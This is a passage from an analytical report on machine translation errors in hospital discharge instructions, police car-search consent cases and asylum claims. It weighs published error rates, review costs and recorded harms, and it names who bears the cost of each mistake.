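Even so, nearly nine in ten were at least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with the software, and over 80 per cent thought it had served their purposes. Workplace training had never mentioned it to 72 per cent of them. Part of their confidence may come from automation bias, the tendency to overrate the accuracy of a machine's advice, but much of it could come from never hearing about the mistakes.

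*Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, 2026) reports a similar survey of 449 Finnish public employees in autumn 2025. Of these, 82 per cent had used automatic translation, and 52 per cent of the users had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 10 per cent in Britain. About 62 per cent used it to communicate with the public or prepare information for them. The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts, and only 18 respondents worked in health or social services, so these figures can't be generalised to Finland as a whole or to its hospitals.

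Many of the Finns were translating between Finnish, Swedish and English, so they could check the output themselves, but they mostly couldn't do this for other languages. About 14 per cent of users had translated from Finnish into Russian, though only six respondents reported knowing any Russian. The researchers had the same problem, since one of them reads neither Finnish nor Swedish. They ran the survey's written answers through DeepL and Google Translate, and Koponen, who reads Finnish, Swedish and English, corrected the results. An official writing to an Arabic speaker may have no colleague who can correct the translation.

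Managers may not know whether their staff rely on machine translation. Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez (2026), in *Reaching multilingual communities*, surveyed 45 people at charities, community groups and councils in the English West Midlands, nearly all in decision-making roles. Ten of 20 charity respondents and 5 of 7 council respondents were unsure whether particular teams relied heavily on machine translation. People from the same organisation sometimes disagreed about whether it used the software at all. Only 5 of 36 said their organisation had a translation policy, and 2 of 34 had received training.

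When these organisations translated health information for their websites, the respondents mentioned unreviewed machine output 9 times, reviewed output 10 times and human translation 6 times. More than half of those who gave a reason for using the software said they had no better alternative. The sample is small, but it suggests that many organisations became buyers in the sense used here without deciding to, when staff opened the software in a browser and nobody weighed the cost of a review.

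### Using a second machine as the checker

A second model can compare the original with the translation in moments, at almost no cost, and send only the doubtful passages to a person. Even a mediocre checker can reduce the number of human reviews, though whether it is worth using depends on how bad the translations are.

The quality estimator that Mehandru and colleagues tested gave its top label, for a meaning consistent with the original, to 2 of the 9 sentences that could do moderate harm or worse. It withheld that label from 7 of the 19 others. For a rough estimate, suppose a hospital sends every passage without the top label to a reviewer who corrects all the errors, and that the estimator performs equally well in every language, which is a generous assumption. If 6 passages in 100 contain a harmful error, about the highest rate that Kong and colleagues found, the hospital would review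 about 39 of the 100, and one or two harmful ones would go out uncorrected.

At the invented prices from the previous section, $10 per review and $50 of harm per error, those reviews cost about $390 and prevent about $230 of harm. They still aren't worth doing, mainly because of the false alarms. A checker that caught the same errors but wrongly flagged fewer than one in five good passages would be worth using, even though reviewing all 100 passages for $1,000 would not be. Better checkers could therefore make some review worthwhile in languages where the software is already fairly good.

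For Somali, by contrast, 92 per cent of the machine's passages in Seattle had an error that could affect care. The same checker would send about 75 of every 100 passages to the reviewer and let about 20 harmful ones through, more than the 13 that graders found in the professional translations. Reviewing the remaining 25 passages would cost about $250 and prevent about $1,000 of harm, so the hospital would do better to skip the checker and have a person read everything.

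These tools are old by 2026 standards. The quality estimator dates from 2021, and the language model that wrote the explanations for Ki and colleagues came out in 2024. Current models are much stronger, and a good one would probably flag fewer harmless passages and miss fewer harmful ones in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. They may also make fewer errors to begin with, which would reduce the need for checking.

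A second model is probably less useful as a checker for languages with little training text. If it learned from much the same Tigrinya as the first, it could easily accept the same wrong word for "antibiotic". Nigatu and colleagues tried two other fixes, rewording the English before translating it and translating through a related language. Neither reliably reduced the clinical risk when the underlying translation was poor, and both introduced new errors. The researchers did not test a second model as a checker, and a strong one might do better, but a hospital could not tell without people who read Tigrinya.

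The checker is therefore a credence good too, though an easier one to deal with. Bilingual graders would need to test it in each language and retest it after each major update, but one test could serve thousands of pages and many hospitals. Getting staff to use it may be harder. Only 74 of the 829 British users had a specialised translation tool from their employer, so a checker that hospitals bought would miss most of the translations their staff now make, unless Google built one into the free page.

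## Translation errors in hospitals

Since 2019, several hospital teams have had bilingual readers grade machine translations, covering more than a dozen languages in total.

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, ran one of the earlier tests at a Los Angeles hospital in 2019 and early 2020. They used Google Translate to translate 20 sentences that emergency staff often type for patients going home into seven languages, then asked 20 bilingual volunteers to explain in English what each translation meant. They excluded interpreters, linguists and health care workers because they wanted to know what an ordinary reader would understand.

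| Language | Volunteers | Judgments that the meaning survived |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 3 | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% |

Only two people judged the Armenian translations, so 55 per cent is a rough figure, and the true one could be between about 38 and 71 per cent.

Some of the errors were ridiculous. Where the English said that the patient could take over-the-counter ibuprofen for pain, the Armenian said "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, a warning that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high became a warning about soybeans. The Chinese error is more dangerous than the Armenian one, which nobody would act on, because doctors do give people on blood thinners advice about food. A patient who believed it might avoid soybeans and keep taking a drug that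 can cause serious bleeding at high levels.

The text on the first Farsi worksheet ran from left to right instead of right to left, so the volunteer couldn't read it. A clinician who doesn't know Farsi could easily have printed the same worksheet for a patient.

Taira and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which professional translators graded Google Translate's versions of discharge instructions. They found 8 per cent of the Spanish and 19 per cent of the Chinese inaccurate, close to the volunteers' 6 and 18 per cent. They judged that 2 per cent of the Spanish and 8 per cent of the Chinese could do harm, fewer than half of the inaccuracies in each language.

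### The Seattle results in full

The test at Seattle Children's Hospital was larger and stricter. Martos and colleagues graded translations of 34 whole instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, comparing each machine translation with a professional one. The instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and staff had built 27 of them from standard templates.

Two professional translators for each language marked six practice instructions, resolved their disagreements, then divided the remaining instructions between them. They scored each passage from 1 to 5 for the effect its errors would have on care. A score of 5 meant no effect, 4 an unclear effect, 3 delayed care, 2 worse care and 1 harm to the patient. The team counted scores of 1 to 3 as "clinically impactful". If a translator was unsure how much an error mattered, two paediatricians decided.

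| Language | Passages with such an error: machine | Passages: professional | Instructions with at least one: machine | Instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 28 of 34 | 13 of 34 |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 30 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 33 of 34 | 11 of 34 |

The software was Azure AI Translator, the dedicated translation model that the hospital had chosen over a general language model after a brief trial.

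Even in Spanish, 8 of the machine-translated instructions had an error that could affect care, compared with 4 of the professionally translated ones. With only 34 instructions, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the machine and the professionals each made such errors in 10 passages.

The team's examples show what each score meant. One translation scored a 3 because it made "limping" unintelligible in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. Another scored a 2 because it turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry". A third scored a 1 because it left out the instruction to take rescue medicine when the child feels unwell. Parents might well question a strange phrase like "changes in poetry", but they have no way to notice that a sentence is missing.

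The Somali machine translations, the worst in this test, were also the least fluent. They averaged 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.8 for the professional translations, so a Somali-speaking parent could probably tell that something was wrong with the page. The Chinese and Vietnamese machine translations averaged about 3, and the Spanish 3.8.

The professional translations' scores suggest that "clinically impactful" errors are not always dangerous. Graders found at least one such error in 20 of the 34 professional Chinese instructions. Many of the errors that scored a 3 probably change very little, though professional translation may also be riskier than hospitals assume. For example, a parent whose child starts limping after a heart procedure would most likely call the hospital whatever the instructions said. Many of the machine's errors probably change very little too, but in languages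 other than Spanish it had between two and a half and seven times as many flawed passages as the professionals.

Training the software on the hospital's own leaflets didn't help much. In a blind comparison, bilingual staff preferred the trained version to the untrained one only in Vietnamese, even though the Spanish version was trained on more than four times as many leaflets. Staff compared just two instructions in each language, so the evidence is limited, but a hospital can't assume that training on its own documents will fix a weak product.

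### Tests that found fewer errors

Other teams have had much better results, including in Chinese and Vietnamese.

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90 per cent of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, and fewer in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally better, especially in Chinese and Russian. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, apparently an early report of the same project, reports accuracy in Chinese of 94.6 per cent for OpenAI's model and 89.5 per cent for Google's on 50 real emergency instructions. If those are shares of sentences and the errors are spread evenly, a 15-sentence page from the better system is more likely than not to contain a mistake, though not necessarily a harmful one.

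*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a test of ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate on 53 real instructions, with the clinicians' spelling mistakes left in. Medical interpreters scored machine and professional translations without knowing which was which, and often mistook the machine translations for professional ones. In Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, both systems scored within half a point of the professionals on a five-point scale on every measure except fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. The rate of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between the machine and professional translations.

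That is hard to reconcile with the Seattle study, where 52 per cent of the machine's Chinese passages had an error that could affect care. The Seattle team allowed the software to score only 0.2 points below the professionals. Its Chinese scored about 0.9 points below them on fluency, meaning and severity, so it would have failed the half-point test as well.

The human translations may explain part of the difference. In the 2026 test they came from medical interpreters, who mainly work with speech, while Seattle paid a translation firm. Weaker human translations would make the machine's look better. The software probably matters too, since Kong and colleagues found a clear gap between two systems' Chinese translations when both were graded in the same way. Seattle briefly compared Azure's translator with a general language model, but on only two instructions in each language. A larger comparison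 would help settle how much the software matters.

Vietnamese results conflict in a similar way. Wu and colleagues tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. An emergency doctor wrote four instructions of 65 to 109 words, adapted from real ones, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. One professional medical translator per language reviewed the translations. The Vietnamese reviewer found no dangerous translations from any of the three systems. Google Translate and Copilot each produced potentially harmful versions of two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones, partly because they mistranslated abbreviations or left them unexplained, while ChatGPT-4 produced none in either language.

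One translator graded all the Vietnamese, so that clean result depends on a single person's judgment. The texts were short, and the doctor wrote them for the study. ChatGPT-4's clean record covers only 12 translations, which is too few to be reassuring. A system that got one translation in ten dangerously wrong would still have more than a 25% chance of making no dangerous errors in 12.

Spanish translations received the best scores. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a general language model from Anthropic, on 100 real instructions from a Boston emergency department. The researchers had first refined their prompt on small batches of other instructions. Two physicians and two certified interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer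 marked one page as substandard because of the phrase used for "concussion", but the team decided on a second look that the phrase was normal.

The reviewers had no professional translation to grade for comparison, so it's hard to know how strict they were. The Seattle graders gave even professional Spanish only 4.2 for fluency. Although the reviewers found no harmful page in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a hospital sending out 30 Spanish pages a day would send nearly one harmful page a day on average.

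Still, four teams using different software have found Spanish machine translation close to professional quality, or more than good enough for their graders. Portuguese has mostly done well too. According to HealthDay's *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese* (2024), an earlier study of 20 standard children's instructions found ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate comparable to professionals in both languages, but with considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. Results for Chinese and Vietnamese varied with the product and the grader. No similar result exists for Somali. ChatGPT-4o's unreviewed Somali was among the worst output in the test by Brewster and colleagues, so a poor choice of product was probably not the only problem in Seattle.

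### Speech

Clinicians also use translation apps to talk to patients. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 recorded extracts of doctors speaking to patients. The extracts averaged 79 words and kept the "ums" and false starts. In early 2026, one of the researchers read them aloud in English to the app, which translated them into six languages, while the interpreters translated the original recordings. Other translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which version was which judged whether the mistakes mattered medically.

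The clinician found a medically significant mistake in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3 per cent) and 4 of the interpreters' (4.8 per cent). The app's translations with mistakes included two of 14 in Spanish, two of 14 in Vietnamese, four in Amharic, five in Arabic, seven in Swahili and eight in Burmese. In one, the doctor told the patient to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache", and the app translated this as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient could take that to mean skipping the medicine on some days.

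Three of the interpreters' four serious mistakes were in Amharic. The Amharic interpreter made language errors in 9 extracts, compared with 6 for the app, but made fewer medically significant errors. The interpreters had completed a four-week course and none had national certification, so they fairly represented those a local clinic might hire.

The study used the same 14 extracts for all six languages, so its sample is smaller than it looks. One researcher checked the app's translations and another checked the interpreters', and the clinician saw only the extracts they had flagged. If one researcher was stricter than the other, that would account for some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4 errors and 28.

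### How old the tested software is

| Study | Software | Strongest languages | Weakest languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Spanish, Tagalog | Armenian, Farsi |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator, on pages from 2023–24 | Spanish | Somali |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate | Spanish, Chinese | Russian |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate, September 2024 | Vietnamese | Albanian |
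| *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate | Chinese | Little difference |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Spanish only | Not tested |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate voice mode, early 2026 | Spanish, Vietnamese | Burmese, Swahili |

The general language models in this table date from 2023 and 2024. Those on sale in December 2026 are several generations newer and far more capable, and they very likely translate better. ChatGPT-4 already outperformed Google Translate in Chinese, Russian and Albanian. Spanish translation had little room to improve even with the older models. The improvement could be large for Somali or Burmese, but none of these studies graded a 2026 language model in those languages.

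The older results also remain relevant as long as clinicians use the older tools. British public service staff mostly used the free version of Google Translate, and Feinberg and colleagues tested the current version of the app. If a hospital buys a better model, it doesn't improve the pages that staff translate on their phones.

### What readers understood

Almost all of these teams graded only the translation, but the London trial in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* also tested readers. In spring 2025 the researchers recruited 123 adults who preferred to receive medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, a related language whose speakers often read Bengali. They asked each one to imagine supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer that the treatment can hold back but not cure. Half read a professional translation of an easy-read booklet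 about the treatment, and half read a Google Translate version.

The researchers chose Google Translate partly because many British hospitals and cancer charities have websites that use Recite Me, an accessibility tool that relies on it. Patients may therefore already be reading cancer information that was translated by Google Translate and that nobody has checked.

Independent assessors marked both booklets by the standards of a professional translation diploma. The machine's version scored 51 out of 100, a fail, and the professional's scored 73, a pass. The machine made 11 critical errors, which completely change the meaning or leave the text unusable, and 19 lesser errors of accuracy. The professional made one critical error and four lesser ones. The machine translated an English explanation that the medicine would help to kill myeloma cells as a Bengali instruction to the patient to kill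 as many as possible.

The main measure of understanding was whether readers correctly answered two questions from a longer test, one on the goal of the treatment and one on whether it could cure myeloma. Ten of the 61 people who read the machine translation got both right, as did 9 of the 60 who read the professional translation. The groups also did not differ significantly in their scores on the whole test, how clear they found the language, or how confident they were that they could explain myeloma to a relative.

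So few people understood either version that the trial could hardly have detected harm from the errors. The question about a cure was true or false, so about 50 per cent of people would get it right by guessing. Only 39 per cent of those who read the machine translation and 48 per cent of those who read the professional one answered correctly, which may be partly because the researchers marked blank answers as wrong. The results are compatible with a professional translation either tripling the odds of understanding or cutting them to a third.

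The second part of the trial gave a clearer result. A week or two later, 91 of the participants attended a simulated appointment where a haematologist and a professional interpreter went through the consent form for the treatment. Some had the usual English form, and others had a form with a professional's Bengali translation alongside the English, line by line. Afterwards, 27 of the 45 people with the bilingual form (60 per cent) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 16 of the 46 with the English form (35 per cent).

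Everyone in the trial had heard the explanation through an interpreter, so the extra understanding came from having it on paper in a language they could read. This is some of the better evidence that a translated page is worth having, a benefit whose size the earlier worked example had to assume. But no one was given a machine-translated form, so the trial doesn't show whether an unreviewed one would have worked as well.

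### Patients who came to harm

The errors described so far did not reach patients, except for any that patients read on hospital websites. The Seattle team translated its instructions for the study, after the families had gone home. To show that a machine translation injured somebody, an investigator would have to establish that staff used the software, that it made an error, that the patient acted on the error, and that this caused the injury. Very few recorded cases come close to establishing all four, and the best known of them does not.

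Awaab Ishak was two years old when he died in Oldham, England, in December 2020. On 19 December his parents took him to an urgent care centre in Rochdale with noisy, difficult breathing, and staff transferred him to Royal Oldham Hospital, where a doctor diagnosed croup. Covid rules let only one parent stay with him, and his mother stayed. She spoke very little English, while his father spoke some. *Awaab Ishak Inquest* (Garden Court North Chambers, 2022), which gives the account of the family's lawyers, reports that the doctor admitted using Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter. The doctor told his mother that Awaab should "go to hospital" if he struggled to breathe again, without saying which one.

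The hospital sent Awaab home on 20 December, and the next day he was worse. A community nursing team told his father by phone that he could take Awaab in himself. The family went back to the Rochdale centre. Awaab stopped breathing there, and his heart stopped on the way to Oldham. A doctor who reviewed the case for the hospital trust told the inquest that Awaab would not have died when he did if he had gone straight to Royal Oldham, where staff could have placed a breathing tube past the blockage.

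In *Inquest Touching the Death of Awaab Ishak*, the coroner, Kearsley, found that prolonged exposure to mould in the family's flat had caused Awaab's illness. She also wrote that the hospital, "using an appropriate translator", should have clearly told the family to call an ambulance or go directly to Royal Oldham. She did not name Google Translate or find that the failings amounted to neglect.

Nobody showed that the app got a word wrong. The doctor's English was vague, so even a perfect translation would have been vague. The nurses left out the same detail when they spoke to Awaab's father without the app. A human interpreter might have made it easier for his mother to ask which hospital, but that is only a guess. Taylor-Stilgoe, do Carmo and Braun (2024), in the magazine *The Linguist*, note that when doctors could do nothing more for Awaab, an Arabic-speaking GP explained the decision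 to the family. They also quote a midwife who said that managers discouraged staff from using telephone interpreters for non-urgent matters because of the cost. Discharging a child who seems to be recovering could easily count as non-urgent.

A Syrian woman in Glasgow had a life-threatening bleed after giving birth in April 2022. BBC's *NHS interpreting service problems contributed to patient deaths* reports that staff could not reach a telephone interpreter at first and spent 15 minutes trying to explain with Google Translate that she needed emergency surgery. She woke the next day to learn that the surgeons had removed her womb. She told the BBC that she had understood some of what staff said and had begged them not to. The health board apologised for any distress but did not uphold her complaint. The app may well have left her less able to take part in the decision, but there is no evidence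 that it changed what the surgeons had to do.

The records are much fuller on patients who had no language help at all. The BBC obtained figures on 2,607 cases in England from 2018 to 2022 in which a baby died or suffered a severe brain injury in the first week of life. Investigators' recommendations mentioned interpreting or other language problems in 80 of them, about 3 per cent. *Lack of interpreters contributed to deaths of 16 children last year* (Strzyżyńska, 2025) reports that panels reviewing child deaths in England named a lack of interpreters as a contributing factor in 16 of the deaths they examined in 2024–25 and 14 the year before. The article also describes a sample of 25 recently arrived mothers whose babies had died. Nearly all needed an interpreter, but a trained one was present at only 6 per cent of their antenatal appointments and on the phone for another 21 per cent.

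Leaving a letter untranslated can also do harm. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS warned over writing to patients in English after child dies* describes a three-year-old from a Romanian family whose MRI scan could not go ahead as planned because the child had eaten. Staff had written on the scan request that the family needed an interpreter, but the booking system sent its standard letter in English. The letter asked the family not to feed the child, but they could pick out only the date, time and place. The child later died after missed cancer scans. Even an unreviewed Romanian translation might well have conveyed the instruction about food.

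None of this means that software is safer than silence. The investigators were looking for missing interpreters, and they found them.

### Why there are so few recorded injuries

If a midwife used an app that mistranslated a warning, an investigator would probably record a language problem or a missing interpreter, since the published counts have no separate category for translation software. A separate category would help only if somebody knew the software had been used, and staff often use their own phones. Reporting systems have also been slow to include AI errors. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, writes that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, began accepting reports of AI errors only in August 2026. Hospitals can report only the errors they notice, and they probably notice few translation errors.

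Injuries also tend to have several causes, as Awaab Ishak's death did, and a sick child may get worse even with the right page.

Patients also have other sources of information. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English instructions, having an interpreter go through them aloud, and asking the patient to repeat them back. Where staff do something like this as well as printing a translation, a parent who has heard the right dose may catch or ignore the wrong one on the page. This is probably one reason graders find many more errors than investigators find injuries. Families who get only the printed translation don't have this protection.

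Hardly anyone has looked for injuries directly. According to Pulse, a review of Google Translate in British general practice found no evidence that anyone had tested whether using it in live conversations with refugees and migrants was safe for patients. A proper test would have to be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of families would return to hospital within a month anyway, and that an unreviewed translation raises this to 12 per cent. That increase would matter a great deal to the families concerned, but researchers would need about 3,800 families in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and the London trial had about 60. Large hospital groups discharge enough patients to run such a study, but they would first have to record which pages software had translated.

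## Translation errors in courts, policing and asylum

While few people have reason to compare a patient's translated page with the original, defense lawyers have strong reason to check any translation the police relied on. As a result, American judges have examined a handful of app translations in detail and decided who should bear the consequences of the errors. Asylum seekers can lose far more because of a wrong word, but there is much less evidence about them.

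### Permission to search a car

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search, but not if the person consents. If the person later disputes the consent, the government has to prove that it was voluntary.

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", and then began asking more questions, including whether he could search the car. Wolting took the answer as a yes and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

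In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas threw out the drug evidence. The trooper, Wolting, testified that he had typed something like "Can I search the car" into Google Translate. It translates that as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", but "buscar" means to look for something. When an interpreter put the Spanish back through the software, it came out as "Can I find the car". The interpreter also counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Just before his supposed consent, he had said something about the front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", which sounds as if he thought the trooper had asked him to find something.

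The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody kept a record of Wolting's questions or their translations. The judge therefore could not tell what Cruz-Zamora had said yes to, and the government lost because it had to prove consent.

Prosecutors also argued that the mistake was Google's. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an illegal search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake. If the judge had agreed, nobody responsible for the error would have faced any consequences for it, because the trooper would have had an excuse and Google was not in court. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not for consent to a search. The trooper, Wolting, had chosen to use the app and had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

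In December 2018, Pennsylvania trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, and the two passed a phone back and forth with Google Translate running. The app stopped recording and began translating whenever either man paused. It left some of Carmenates's long answers untranslated and turned one into a string of words about a bear, a girl and a coat. Hoy had copies of a Spanish consent form in his car, but he used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates, standing in the cold without a jacket, said "si" and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag, which contained marijuana. He found about 39 pounds in all.

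Three judges of the state's Superior Court allowed the evidence, but the court withdrew that decision and reheard the case before nine judges. Writing for them in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, Judge Dubow (2021) upheld the trial judge's order to exclude the evidence. The court gave heavy weight to the unused form and to the word "see". The app may have translated that word correctly, since the vagueness was in Hoy's English. A professionally prepared form would have fixed this too, because someone would have chosen precise wording well before the stop.

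### Judges who cannot read the translation

In other cases, courts did not suppress the evidence. Corporal Mark Conrad, from the same Pennsylvania force, stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza in February 2020 and spoke to her through Google Translate. At one point the app translated her as saying that her boyfriend was "a trailer", when she meant that he drove a truck. Conrad said he would like to search the car to make sure, "okay?", and she nodded. He found a large package of fentanyl.

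In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled that Ramirez-Mendoza had not consented to a search of the car. According to an FBI linguist's transcript, Google Translate turned Conrad's request into a statement that he liked to search the car, which a driver might well take as an order. The judge added that the app "need only fail once" to undo a suspect's consent, in a passage reproduced in *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*. But the fentanyl stayed in evidence, because police may search a car without consent or a warrant if they have sufficient grounds to suspect a crime.

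The judge also objected that the prosecution had not shown that "registrar", the verb the app apparently used, means "to search". Spanish speakers do use it for police searching a car or a house, and it is a better choice than "buscar", which Google Translate gave the Kansas trooper. But the prosecutors had not called the linguist to testify, so the judge had no evidence of what the word meant.

A Kentucky case may involve the same misunderstanding. A state trooper typed his questions into Google Translate, and the driver, Javier Ceja-Torres, answered in English and nodded when asked for permission to search. On appeal, Ceja-Torres produced screenshots of the app translating "search" with the Spanish word for "register", probably "registrar" again, which has both meanings. Judge Griffin (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, upheld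 the search because nothing showed that the app had mistranslated anything at this stop and the driver had not seemed confused. Ceja-Torres is serving a 108-month sentence.

The missing record of the questions counted against the government in Kansas, while the lack of evidence about the translation counted against the driver in Kentucky. Part of the difference is procedural, because an appeals court defers to the trial judge's view of the facts, and the two trial judges had taken different views. The Kentucky driver also seems to have understood more.

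The Kansas and Pennsylvania federal judgments discuss two more cases. In Texas, a trooper used the word "buscar", as in the Kansas case, but he had first asked in English and pointed to his eyes and the car (also described in Grosdidier, 2019, *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*). The driver then opened the trunk. In Georgia, a certified translation of the recorded conversation confirmed that the driver had agreed.

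| Driver, state and year of ruling | Did the court accept the consent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, Texas, 2017 | Yes, and it found that the officer acted in good faith | Admitted |
| Cruz-Zamora, Kansas, 2018 | No | Excluded |
| Mendez-Bernal, Georgia, 2020 | Yes | Admitted |
| Carmenates, Pennsylvania, 2021 | No | Excluded |
| Ramirez-Mendoza, Pennsylvania, 2021 | No | Admitted on other grounds |
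| Ceja-Torres, Kentucky, 2025 | Yes | Admitted |

In most of the six cases, police who used the app were allowed to keep their evidence, but the cases can't establish how often the app fails at the roadside.

### How exclusion returns the cost to the police

When a judge excludes evidence from a search, prosecutors can't use it, and a drug case often fails without the drugs. The exclusionary rule is meant to deter police misconduct. In the terms used for hospitals, it raises *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the organisation that chose the software.

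An injured patient rarely gets as far as a lawsuit, but a criminal defendant already has a lawyer and, facing years in prison, a strong motive to look for mistakes. He doesn't have to put a value on his injury, or even show that the translation was wrong, if the government can't prove that he understood what he was told.

Avoiding the error is also very cheap, because a request to search a car is the same at every stop. A police force can have a professional translate it once and then print the form thousands of times for almost nothing, whereas a hospital pays for a new review of each patient's discharge page. Even a small risk of losing a case should make the form worth using.

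Yet Hoy left the forms in his car, and Conrad testified that he had not considered using one. Habit may explain this, but a clear question is also easier to refuse. A police force may therefore gain when a driver doesn't realise that he can say no, whereas a hospital gains nothing when a parent misreads a dose. Suppose, with invented figures, that troopers using the app find drugs in 20 cars and courts throw out two of the cases. The force would have lost the same number if the troopers had used a clear form and two of the 20 drivers had refused. Excluding evidence gives the police a reason to use the form only if they would lose more cases that way than by asking clearly.

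Excluding evidence also does nothing for the other 80 drivers, who may have misunderstood the question just as badly. The police found nothing in their cars, so there is no trial and nothing to exclude. Their only remedy is to sue over a search that kept them at the roadside for perhaps half an hour.

There is little sign so far that the rulings changed police practice. The trial judge excluded the evidence against Carmenates in June 2019. Less than eight months later, while prosecutors were appealing, Conrad was using the same app on the same interstate. *Miranda Warnings Translations*, from NAJIT, an American association of court interpreters and translators, cites a survey of three law enforcement agencies in Nevada, where a fifth of the population speaks Spanish. None of the agencies had a Spanish text of the warning that police must give before questioning a suspect in custody, and one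 officer reported resorting to Google Translate.

Judges can make the police face similar consequences for using other AI tools. In November 2026, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), an Arizona judge released a man accused of drunk driving after learning that the arresting officer had used AI in the report. The case could still return to court.

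### An arrest without a trial

Excluding evidence at trial does not help someone the police arrest by mistake and then release. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning roughly "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest, according to news reports from the time cited in The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a working interpreter.

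Facebook apologised. The police had relied on its free translation without having hired the company, and the man was held for several hours. An Arabic-speaking officer could have prevented the arrest by reading the short original caption, so checking would have taken almost no effort here too. But the arrest also did the police very little harm.

A more recent case involved an error in transcribing English speech. Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, describes a Michigan prosecution in which the government supplied an AI transcript of a suspect's interview. In the transcript, he said "But I need to have an attorney here", which might have obliged the police to stop. The judge listened to the recording and heard a question instead: "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Because the interview was in English, the judge could correct the error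 alone. If the suspect had been speaking Pashto, the judge would have needed a reason to doubt the transcript and then an interpreter to check it.

### Asylum seekers

People who ask for asylum in the United States have to prove their own case. They typically submit a written account in English and then answer questions through an interpreter. If the two accounts differ, the official may decide that the applicant is lying. Although a gap in the evidence about a car search tends to hurt the government, and a mistranslation there might free a drug dealer, gaps and contradictions in an asylum file hurt the applicant, so a mistranslation could lead to a refugee being sent home.

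In the best-known example, a US agency reportedly rejected a Pashto-speaking Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written and spoken accounts did not match. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, alleges that the mismatch arose because an automated translation of her statement changed "I" to "we". The allegation rests on a single 2023 news article, in which a translator, Uma Mirkhail, recalled the case from 2020.

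Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation?*, tells what appears to be the same story, citing a television interview. In his version, the language was Dari and an immigration judge made the decision. Neither account names the software or quotes the ruling, and outsiders can't easily check the details because asylum files are confidential. The error is plausible, and an official could well treat "we" as a contradiction if the applicant later said she had been alone. But nobody has published evidence that the error decided the case.

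It is also unclear who ran the software, though the woman bore the loss either way. The database lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the deployer. If that is right, she was clearly a third party, harmed by a tool that the agency chose and used to judge her. If she or a helper ran it, she was closer to the caregiver who photographs English medicine instructions at home.

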